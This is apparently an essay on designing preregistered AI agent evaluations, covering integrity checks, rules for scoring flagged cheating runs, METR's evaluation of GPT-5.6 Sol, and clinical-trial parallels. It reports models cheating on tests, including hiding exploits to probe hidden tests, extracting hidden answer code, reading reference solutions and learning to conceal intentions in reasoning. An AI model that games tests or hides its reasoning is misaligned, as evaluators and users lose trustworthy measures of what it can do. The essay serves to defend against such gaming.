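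Other figures looked better. All 1,890 planned result files were complete, all 30 newly written cases had passed validation, and Singh had not needed to exclude a single run from the comparison. The more elaborate system also repeated fewer errors, at a rate of 14.2% compared with 22.5%, and cost slightly less per success. (On another measure it did much worse: only 26% of the memories it retrieved were useful, compared with 56% for the simpler system.)

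Singh's preregistration ruled out most of these routes. It requires the paper to report a null result on the primary comparison if there is one, and it lists analyses that cannot replace that comparison, including results for subgroups of cases, a less strict statistical test and "hygiene analysis".

"Hygiene analysis" covers how the tested systems handle memory: whether they use outdated facts, bring in irrelevant ones, apply an instruction too widely or repeat an error. Despite its name, it measures the candidates rather than the integrity of the evaluation. A similar list elsewhere in the plan does include two integrity-oriented measures: the pass rate in the earlier "warm-up" sessions, which helps show whether later failures come from missing memory, and a set of diagnostics on how the test cases were written. Singh must report the figures on that list, which also includes cost, but cannot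 use them in place of the primary analysis.

The plan does not mention completion counts, and in the finished paper they help support a different headline claim, that the benchmark works. The plan did allow a null result to be reported as a finding about the benchmark, and Singh is careful to call the clean validation record "evidence of process completion, not a license for broad validity language". Still, a list of banned substitutes covers only the ones its author thought of, while a ban on the whole category of integrity metrics would cover the rest.

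I think the third argument fails against an evaluator who registers log completeness as the primary metric before the run. That evaluator isn't choosing a metric to suit the results, and the first half of the rule already forbids switching. The other three arguments have to deal with the sponsor who plans ahead. The third argument's added benefit is mostly practical, because a reader can recognise an integrity metric in a headline without finding the plan and checking whether someone departed from it.

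### When a check becomes a target

Hullman argues against automated quality filters using the economic idea that rewarding a visible sign of a hard-to-observe quality should lead people to put more effort into the sign and less into other valuable work. She concludes that no automated reviewer is immune to gaming. Her paper is a theoretical argument about peer review and does not measure the effect in AI evaluations.

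Log completeness would be easy to game. Suppose B's agent runs ten commands and the log records nine of them fully. B's developer could have the agent combine all ten into one script, which the log would show as a single, fully recorded step. Completeness would rise from 90% to 100%, even though a reviewer would have less detail to work with. The developer wouldn't have cheated by the usual standards, but the metric would no longer measure how well a reviewer can see what the agent did.

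*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a self-reporting agent that reports success every time if it receives any bonus for unverified success. This follows directly from the payment rule, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. In Su's experiment with two language models, merely describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success. The pressure in AI evaluation is more likely to come through developers, who decide what to train for and which version to release.

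Training a model against a check can damage the check. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those intentions while it continues to misbehave. For much the same reason, METR was reassured by OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning.

Integrity checks need special protection because evaluators use them to detect gaming of other metrics. The primary metric is always a target, and developers often game pass rates. An integrity check may catch them when they do, but if the check has itself become the target, the evaluator may have no other way to detect gaming.

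A harder version of the objection is that the bar doesn't remove the pressure, because if too many flags can make an evaluation fail, developers have a reason to avoid flags, honestly or not. That is true, and an evaluator can at best limit the reward for avoiding them. Once both agents have cleared a fixed threshold for logging, moving from 95% to 99% gains nothing. A developer just below the threshold still has a strong incentive to game it, which is one reason to keep some checks secret until the end, such as which runs will be reviewed manually.

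### When cheating is the subject

Some evaluations are about cheating, such as the UK AI Security Institute's study of attempts to cheat on hacking tasks. The cheating rate can be the primary metric in such a study because it is the outcome being measured. Whether it can be primary in another evaluation depends on what that evaluation claims. The integrity checks in a study of cheating are the detector's sensitivity and the completeness of the logs, and neither can replace the cheating rate.

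B's sponsor could then say that the real claim was always that B is the more transparent agent. To prevent this, the registered plan must specify the claim as well as the metric. The sponsor can still start a new evaluation of transparency, with its own plan and a suitable metric. Log completeness alone would be a poor choice, since a log can be complete but unreadable.

Zhu and Zhang made this kind of change properly. Their original project required the observer to agree with itself before the project could start. After the project failed, they preregistered new studies of that agreement. In one, they compared repeats on the same day with repeats across days and found almost no difference (0.805 and 0.800). In another, the median agreement at four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Agreement was an outcome metric in these studies because their claims were about agreement, and the original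 project still counted as a failure.

An evaluation can keep integrity metrics out of the primary role and still report misconduct openly. If B's sponsor reports 520 clean passes, it should report the 200 flagged passes in the same paragraph, and the summary should include both numbers for readers who see nothing else.

An integrity finding can also void a result completely, so it can determine whether there is a result to report without being the result itself. An audit of Singh's first run found that agents could read files outside their task folder and could reach hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh stopped using those results as positive evidence, moved the agents into isolated containers and ran the benchmark again. METR did not consider any of its main capability estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating.

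### Building the exclusion into the plan

An evaluator can turn the bar into four requirements for the registered plan:

1. Every metric on the list gets a role before the first run, and anything not listed is exploratory.
2. Only an outcome metric can fill the primary field.
3. Nobody changes a role after unblinding, the moment when someone who could alter the plan first sees results for each agent.
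4. Integrity checks act as pass-or-void conditions with fixed thresholds. If the evaluation meets them all, the evaluator goes on to the primary metric. If it fails one, there is no verdict for either side.

A registry for A and B could look like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Metric | What it measures | Role | Rule fixed before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passes as a share of tasks | Outcome | Primary | The decision rule in the plan, with a 3-point smallest difference that matters |
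| Running time per task | Speed | Secondary | Report it whatever the primary result |
| Cost per task | Cost | Guardrail | A may cost at most $1.00 more than B |
| Steps fully logged | Integrity | Condition | At least 90% for each agent, or no verdict |
| Runs with a recorded result | Integrity | Condition | At least 990 of 1,000 for each agent, or no verdict |
| Test connection to an outside website | Integrity | Condition | The connection must fail, or no verdict |
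| Cheats found in 100 unflagged passes per agent | Integrity | Condition | At most 2 for each agent, or no verdict until people have read every pass |
| Flagged passes | Integrity | Reported beside the headline | Count them as failures |
| Anything else | Any | Exploratory | It can suggest a claim for a new evaluation |

A logged 91% of its steps and B logged 99%. Both meet the logging condition, so B's higher rate doesn't count in its favor. A costs $0.90 more per task, which is within the guardrail. If the other conditions hold, A wins on clean passes.

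The plan needs to fix the thresholds in advance, just as it does the primary metric. If it had required 95% of steps, agent A would have failed the condition and there would have been no verdict. Checking the conditions with the agents' names hidden, before calculating any pass rates, gives further protection.

Each condition also has error rates. If 1% of an agent's unflagged passes are cheats, a random sample of 100 will contain more than two cheats about 8% of the time, and with two such agents the chance of an unnecessary delay is about 15%. If 5% are cheats, the sample will still meet the condition about 12% of the time. An evaluator who wants lower error rates can draw a larger sample.

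Thresholds can also be impossible to meet. Zhu and Zhang simulated a much larger version of their study, with 748,000 calls, and it passed in none of 500 runs. They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 calls, roughly 2% of the number in their actual study, would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

Flagged passes are not a pass-or-void condition in this registry because voiding a comparison between two agents helps whichever one was losing. If the plan cancelled the comparison whenever more than 10% of an agent's runs were flagged, B, with at least 20% flagged, would escape defeat by cheating more. A candidate's misconduct should instead count against that candidate. Void conditions are for faults in the comparison, such as a leaked answer file or a broken scorer.

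Software can reject a plan whose primary metric has a disallowed label, but it can't check whether the label is accurate, so a person has to compare the metric with the claim. For a claim about solving tasks, that person can ask whether an agent could get a perfect score on the metric while failing every task. Log completeness, a low flag rate and a low cost all fail this test.

### Two existing designs

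Singh's preregistration for DreamBench-SWE lists conditions that stop the study or downgrade it to a pilot. These include a leak of the hidden answers, one memory system being able to read another's records, the editing or removal of any test case after someone has seen outcomes, and the exclusion of more than 5% of runs for either side of the primary comparison.

Some failed checks affect only particular claims. The plan required an agent with no external memory to pass at least 80% of the warm-up sessions, so that its later failures would clearly come from missing memory. It passed 287 of 360, or 79.7%, one session short. Singh kept the results but stopped attributing every later failure to missing memory alone. The same agent passed every scored run in two categories of test case, which left no room for memory to help, so Singh dropped the claims about those categories. This seems better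 than voiding 60 cases over one session, but only because the plan tied each threshold to a particular claim. Without that link, an evaluator could choose the milder consequence whenever they liked the result.

The Discovery Certification Protocol, the audit procedure in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, treats numerical results and audit validity as separate requirements. It tests whether an AI research agent has found something useful that similar agents can't reach without that agent's experimental results. A claim gets one of four labels: pass, refuted, inconclusive or not evaluated. To pass, it must meet the numerical requirements and have a valid audit. A valid audit requires, among other things, that the model and budget match the registration, that every attempt stay in the records, and that the agents commit their outputs before anyone returns the private scores. If the audit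 is incomplete, the claim is labeled "inconclusive", however good the score.

In one deliberately small test, the agent scored 1.0, the maximum, but the claim was still inconclusive because the few control runs could only establish that the setup worked at least 7% of the time. In two full-size audits, 45 successes in 45 controls raised that lower limit to 89%, above the required 80%. Passing also required the numerical results, so extra controls could not make up for a weak discovery.

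The protocol also separates a candidate's failures from faults in the comparison. Under an amended rule for one dataset, a run that times out counts as a failed attempt if the right model was working and nobody had tampered with the protected data. Using the wrong model or a forbidden tool leaves the comparison incomplete. That treatment of forbidden tools would be risky for A and B, where a loser could exploit it. It is safer here because the person claiming a discovery bears the burden of proof and gains nothing from an inconclusive result.

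The protocol doesn't state a general rule about primary metrics, and its record so far is limited. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* describes audits that its own authors ran and checked, and no independent authority has yet issued a formal certificate. The procedure is meant to guard against claimants with a stake in the result, so an audit by outsiders would be a much better test of it.

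## How flagged runs should count in the primary result

Integrity metrics still affect the primary result even when they are barred from being the primary metric. The plan for agents A and B uses the share of clean passes as the primary metric, and a pass is clean only if nobody flagged it. The evaluation has 250 flagged passes, so the decision about how to count them determines which agent wins.

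### Three scoring rules for the same runs

| Flagged passes | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead in points (95% interval) | Verdict under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 600 of 1,000 (60.0%) | 520 of 1,000 (52.0%) | 8.0 (3.7 to 12.3) | A is better |
| Count as successes | 650 of 1,000 (65.0%) | 720 of 1,000 (72.0%) | −7.0 (−11.1 to −2.9) | Inconclusive, just |
| Dropped | 600 of 950 (63.2%) | 520 of 800 (65.0%) | −1.8 (−6.4 to 2.7) | Inconclusive |

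The intervals assume that the two agents' results are independent. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, the second interval would run from −9.9 to −4.1 and B would be better. The same 2,000 runs could then support a win for A, a win for B or no verdict.

Counting flagged passes as failures measures how often an agent solves a task within the rules. Buyers usually want to know this, since an agent that switches off a failing test leaves the bug in place. If flagged passes count as successes, the result measures how often an agent passes by any means. That is a poor guide to coding skill, but it may interest someone who worries about what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions.

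If an evaluation drops flagged passes, its primary result measures how often each agent solves the tasks on which it wasn't caught cheating. Those tasks differ from agent to agent, so the comparison isn't neutral.

### What dropping a run assumes

A's 63.2% covers 950 tasks and B's 65.0% covers 800. If B cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, dropping those runs removes its hardest tasks from its score, while A is still scored on most of them.

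Restricting the comparison to tasks on which neither agent was flagged doesn't fully solve this, because B's cheating then determines which of A's results count. Suppose all 50 of A's flagged tasks are among B's 200, which leaves 800 tasks to compare. B's rate on them is 65.0%. A's rate is 56.3% (450 passes) if it solved all 150 tasks on which only B was flagged, and 75.0% (600 passes) if it failed them all.

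Dropping flagged runs also amounts to a guess about what would have happened without the cheating. B's 65.0% would be its rate on all 1,000 tasks if it had honestly solved 130 of the 200 flagged ones. More generally, suppose both agents would have honestly solved the same share q of their flagged tasks. A would then have solved 600 + 50q tasks and B 520 + 200q, so A leads if q is below 80/150, or about 53%. The failure rule sets q at 0 and the success rule sets it at 1. An agent that cheats mostly when it is stuck probably has a low q, which favours A, but one that takes every shortcut it finds could have a high q.

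If the evaluator drops every flagged run, including failed attempts to cheat, the model also benefits from those failed attempts. If 80 of B's 280 failures were such attempts, dropping them too would raise its rate from 65.0% to 72.2%.

Dropping flagged runs is more defensible when the task itself is faulty. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system for coordinating AI coding agents on CooperBench, a benchmark in which pairs of features have to work together. After excluding 183 broken pairs, they report success on 371 of the remaining 469, or 79.1%. Counting the broken pairs as failures would give 56.9%, but that figure would partly measure the benchmark's faults. Excluding pairs is fair if the same ones are removed for every system and the choice doesn't depend on which pairs a system solved.

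### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR faced this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this type can be written as:

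p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, so a model with an 11-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 11 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

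METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. It also published what the other two rules would give.

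| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks to begin with, and dropping the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. If β is 1, a horizon of 11.3 hours implies a 41% chance of success on a 16-hour task, while a horizon of 270 hours implies 94%. METR would need clean attempts at long tasks to tell these two cases apart.

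The rule also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours places Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whose preview version METR had estimated at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, including the one from its own standard rule. Readers could not have learned this from that figure's confidence interval, which was proportionally narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12. The upper limit is about 13 times the lower one, compared with 8 times for Sol. These intervals describe the uncertainty that remains once every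 run has a score, and don't cover doubt about whether the scores are right.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable fallback but a weaker one, because the scores came from Sol's developer, OpenAI, and the long-term trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

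The choice of rule also seems to have mattered for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, though the evidence is poor. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours when it counts as success. The article is labelled "AI-Generated", attributes the figures to "an observer", and wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can operate on its own. METR lists GPT-5.4 as an addition to its chart on 10 April 2026, but the accompanying text gives no figure for it. If Smith's numbers are right, counting cheating as success would have moved GPT-5.4 from well behind Claude Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead, though Opus's interval is so wide that this lead would mean almost nothing.

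METR's standing rule settled which figure to lead with, so nobody there had to choose between 11.3, 71 and 270 hours after seeing them. That rules out one kind of metric shopping. But no scoring rule could show how Sol would have done on the long tasks if it hadn't cheated.

More long tasks would help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models design evaluations and METR researchers score them. A model can't pass that task by extracting the answers to a hidden test, though it might still find ways to impress the people scoring it. Evaluators still need a rule for handling cheating on tasks that are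 scored automatically.

### How clinical trials handle the same problem

Clinical trials have a close equivalent. Suppose a trial compares two painkillers, and some patients take an extra "rescue" drug because the pain is too bad. Their final pain scores no longer reflect the assigned drug alone. Statisticians call taking the rescue drug an intercurrent event, which is an event after treatment starts that affects how the outcome can be interpreted or whether it exists.

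ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* supplements the international guideline on statistical principles for trials. It has researchers define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate, which includes how to handle each kind of intercurrent event. The addendum lists five strategies for handling these events, and each has a counterpart for flagged runs.

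| Strategy | Patient who takes the rescue drug | Flagged run |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final pain score anyway | Count a flagged pass as a success |
| Composite | Count taking the rescue drug as a treatment failure | Count the run as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use pain scores from before the rescue drug | Score only the work done before the cheat |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the score without the rescue drug | Estimate the result without the cheat |
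| Principal stratum | Compare patients who wouldn't take the rescue drug under either treatment | Compare tasks on which neither agent would cheat |

Dropping flagged runs is not one of the listed strategies. It most resembles the principal stratum strategy, but that strategy requires the same tasks for both agents. An AI evaluator can use it more easily than a trial statistician can, because both agents can attempt every task, whereas a patient in most trials gets only one of the treatments. But one run per task isn't enough to identify the right tasks, since an agent may cheat on one attempt and not on the next.

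The hypothetical strategy is also easier with software, because the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again, which is impossible with a patient. If A then solved 15 of its 50 flagged tasks and B solved 60 of its 200, A would lead by 61.5% to 58.0%. Scoring the work done before the cheat is harder, because most coding tasks have no partial credit.

The parallel is weakest for the treatment policy strategy. A patient who takes a rescue drug may really feel better, and a doctor choosing a treatment may reasonably want to count that benefit, but an agent that copies an answer key has produced nothing a user could rely on elsewhere. The treatment policy strategy is therefore usually wrong for a claim about an agent's coding skill, although it is common in medicine.

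### A rule that an evaluator can register

The rule for counting flagged runs should depend on the claim being tested. Counting cheating as failure is cautious if the claim is that an agent is good enough for a job, because an agent that cheats gets no credit even if it could have solved the task honestly. The same rule is incautious if the claim is that an agent is too weak to be dangerous, because it can make a capable agent look weak. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities could register a primary rule that counts cheating as success, or require that the claim hold under both rules.

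For A and B, the existing plan says that flagged passes count as failures. It needs a few more entries:

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Flagged run | Two reviewers independently find that the agent broke a written rule or exploited a fault in the test; a third decides if they disagree |
| Failed attempt to cheat, then an honest solution | Counts as a failure |
| Blinding | Reviewers see runs from both agents in random order, without names |
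| Other scoring rules | Report the result with flagged passes as successes, and with flagged tasks removed for both agents |
| Flag limit | An agent with flagged passes in more than 5% of its runs cannot win; if both agents exceed 5%, there is no comparison |

The opposite choice would also be reasonable for the second entry. An agent that tries to open an answer file, fails, and then fixes the bug has shown that it can fix the bug. Counting the run as a failure saves reviewers from deciding whether the attempt helped, but it understates the agent's ability.

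Blinding matters because a few decisions can change the verdict. If reviewers cleared 7 of B's 200 flagged passes and none of A's, the interval for A's lead would extend below 3 points and the result would become inconclusive. If the agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, reviewers would have to clear 20 to have the same effect. A reviewer who hopes that B wins could clear that many without noticing any bias.

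METR has several people check the runs that its software and staff flag, but its description of the process doesn't mention hiding the model's name. Hiding it would be difficult when METR is testing one new model. It is easier with two models, although a reviewer may recognise an agent by its writing style or its tools. The evaluator can check the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which agent produced each run. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

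Reporting results under other scoring rules is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an analysis with different choices to see whether the conclusion holds. ICH uses the term more narrowly, for analyses that test the assumptions behind a single estimand. By that definition, using a stricter threshold for the cheating detector would be a sensitivity analysis, but scoring flagged passes by a different rule would be a supplementary analysis because it changes the estimand. An evaluation of agents should include both, because detectors make mistakes.

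Trial statisticians already follow a similar plan. Under the ICH E9 addendum, as summarised in ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, researchers specify the main analysis and a suitable sensitivity analysis in advance. They report the number and timing of intercurrent events in each treatment group, and change an estimand only by amending the protocol. For A and B, this would mean reporting the 50 and 200 flagged passes alongside the pass rates, and perhaps how far into each run the cheating began.

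A sensitivity analysis can also show which claims hold up when the analysis changes. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which is another case of dropping inconvenient runs. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At least with respect to the human times, METR's data therefore support a claim about the pace of progress better than a claim about any one model's horizon. The reanalysis didn't test the treatment of cheating.

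Reporting results under alternative rules lets evaluators choose the result they prefer, unless the plan also states how those results may be used. In the plan for A and B, only the failure rule determines the verdict. If another rule reverses the order, the report must say so next to the headline result and claim only that "A solves more tasks within the rules", not that A is the more capable agent.

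### Who sets the flag limit, and what it costs

Under the plan, an agent that exceeds the flag limit cannot win, but the other agent still can if it stays within the limit. This prevents a losing agent from voiding the comparison by cheating more. B has flagged passes in 20% of its runs and cannot win, but A, at exactly 5%, still can. If both exceed the limit, no comparison is possible, but neither agent can cause that alone.

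The 5% limit allows for the possibility that all of B's flagged passes were honest, in which case its true pass rate would be its clean rate plus its flagged rate. If an evaluator expects A to lead by 8 points and considers 3 points the smallest difference that matters, a flagged rate of up to 5% for B would still leave A at least 3 points ahead. The measured lead is also subject to sampling error, so a careful evaluator might choose a lower limit.

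Limiting the percentage of flagged runs works poorly for a measure such as the time horizon, which depends heavily on a few tasks. A model that cheated only on METR's five longest tasks would have cheated on about 2% of the suite, but those tasks most affect a long horizon. For such a measure, it is better to limit the ratio between the results under different rules. The success rule multiplied Sol's estimate by at least 24 and, on Smith's figures, GPT-5.4's by about 2.3. A maximum ratio of 2 would have excluded both estimates, while a maximum of 3 would have excluded only Sol's.

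METR had warned since May 2026, before it tested Sol, that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That limit ruled out the estimates of 71 and 270 hours, but METR appears to have decided not to trust the 11.3-hour estimate after seeing the results. It had little to gain from that decision, since it gave up a headline figure for a prominent new model. Another evaluator could use the same freedom to declare an unwelcome result "not robust" and accept a welcome one, so any such limit belongs in the plan.

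The developer is the wrong party to set the flag limit. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer that also set the flag limit could decide which results were fit to publish without having to block any. The evaluator has a milder conflict of interest, because an evaluation with no result is hard to publish. People who will rely on the result, such as buyers or regulators, have the best reason to weigh a wrong answer against no answer. On a public benchmark, the maintainer could set one limit for all models.

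If both agents exceed a strict limit, the $7,100 spent on the 2,000 runs of A and B produces no comparison. The public may also have no figure for the models it most wants to know about, as happened with Sol.

Repairing the test is often cheaper than abandoning it. Once the evaluator has closed the loopholes, both agents can repeat every task on which either was flagged. That is 200 to 250 tasks, depending on how much the two sets overlap, and costs $1,420 to $1,775. Both agents have to repeat all of them, because otherwise the one that cheated more would get more second attempts. The plan has to provide for the rerun in advance, and the original flags stay in the report even if neither agent cheats the second time.

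## What preregistration has achieved, and the objections to it

The plan for agents A and B now includes a claim, a primary metric, four integrity conditions and a flag limit. The work of writing it is worthwhile only if such plans change what people report. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, where laws in the US and elsewhere require researchers to register clinical trials and their outcomes in advance.

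### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). All 25 trials published in 2000 or later were registered before publication, but none of the 30 earlier trials were.

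Seventeen of the older trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the newer ones (8%). A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005).

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers in the older trials could measure many things and lead with the most successful. Seven of the 30 older papers did not name a primary outcome. Among the 25 newer trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to lead with those benefits, and the 12 trials include neither of the two that succeeded on their primary outcome, 14 of the 25 (56%) would have been reported as successes, which is almost exactly the older rate.

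This is suggestive, but registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, though they did check some alternatives. Tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the drop, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They accept that better routine care may have left less room for a new treatment to help.

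The newer trials may also have shown fewer benefits because they used outcomes that are harder to change, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. It is easier to change someone's weight, blood pressure or artery width than their risk of a heart attack. On a rough sort of the outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 older trials used the easier kind, compared with 4 of the 25 newer ones. Among the trials that counted illness or death, 7 of 14 older ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 newer ones.

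Deaths from any cause are a useful check because researchers have little choice about how to count them. Five older trials showed a significant reduction in deaths, and at most one newer trial did. The difference could be chance (p = 0.29). If it is real, freedom to choose the outcome can't easily be the whole explanation.

Null results are common in very large trials generally. Of the 120 trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The NHLBI's 8% is lower, though with only 25 trials the underlying rate could be as high as about 26%.

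### Outcomes that changed between registry and journal

Registration prevents outcome switching only if someone compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change an outcome after a trial starts, as long as the paper declares the change and gives the reason. *COMPare* therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting.

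Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had a discrepancy that needed correcting. That figure overstates the problems with the main claims, because it also includes missing secondary outcomes and undeclared new outcomes (an average of 5.4 new ones per trial). Papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 registered primary outcomes, and 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely.

Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 review of eight studies that did. It found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

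They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
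| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Journals with more public protocols also reported more of their primary outcomes correctly. Authors may stick to a plan when readers can see it, but five journals are too few to establish that, and the *BMJ*'s figure is based on four outcomes.

The journals' replies help explain why registered outcomes go unreported. Editors at the *Annals* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". The first point is true, and CONSORT already allows for it. *JAMA* treated mismatches as a problem for the people who run registries. The *New England Journal* denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT, and said any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol. That comparison took Goldacre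 and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and in one reply the journal's editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it.

Goldacre and colleagues also departed from their plan by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and they declared both. They recorded 756 discrepancies and know of two that they got wrong.

### A retracted paper about replicability

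The most awkward case for preregistration is a paper that recommended it, published by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories tested 16 new findings about social behaviour and tried to replicate one another's results. With large samples, preregistration and open methods, they obtained the expected effect in 86% of replication attempts. Earlier analyses had reported rates of 30% to 70%, according to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The Center for Open Science presented the paper in *the reforms are working* as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable. Its executive director, Brian Nosek, led one of the four laboratories.

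The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice. One of the journal's concerns was that the measures and analyses behind the claim in the retracted paper's title had not been preregistered, although the paper said they had. According to the notice, the outcome measures and analyses were also chosen "with knowledge of the data".

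Bak-Coleman and Devezer, whose critique prompted the investigation, write in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies, known as the decline effect. Replicability was not the outcome of interest. A blog post from twelve days after publication, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), had already criticised the plan for describing other calculations at length but never defining replicability. Critics could establish what the plan contained only because it was public.

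The authors attributed the problem to mistakes. *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes them as saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors". According to UNSW, an Australian university, some of them also posted a history of the project, and the journal invited them to revise and resubmit the study. A commenter who appears to be one of the critique's authors disputes both accounts, saying that the retraction was not about an embarrassing mistake and that the editors only left open the possibility of a new paper.

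The comment appears under a post by Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she describes a deeper fault in the paper: the "original discoveries" were sometimes effects from pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory tests. It was therefore unclear what the 86% should be compared with, and preregistering the comparison would not have fixed this.

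The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration improves replicability, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails to do so. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found a lower replication rate, 151 of 274 claims (55%), but this doesn't show that preregistration fails either. Those claims came from papers published between 2009 and 2018, so the project didn't test Protzko and colleagues' methods.

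### Tuned prompts and the next model

An AI researcher can run a released model as often as they like and register the plan afterwards, whereas a clinical researcher can't see patients' results before treating them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a safeguard for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

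They tested whether this stops p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the wanted result) on two tasks where the wanted result was false. In one, a model decided whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, so the right answer was presumably always no. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a claim that people ate less on it would be false.

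Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations, such as a leading prompt or a higher randomness setting. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model.

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Blocking rate (95% interval) |
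|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 74% (54% to 88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 73% (58% to 84%) |

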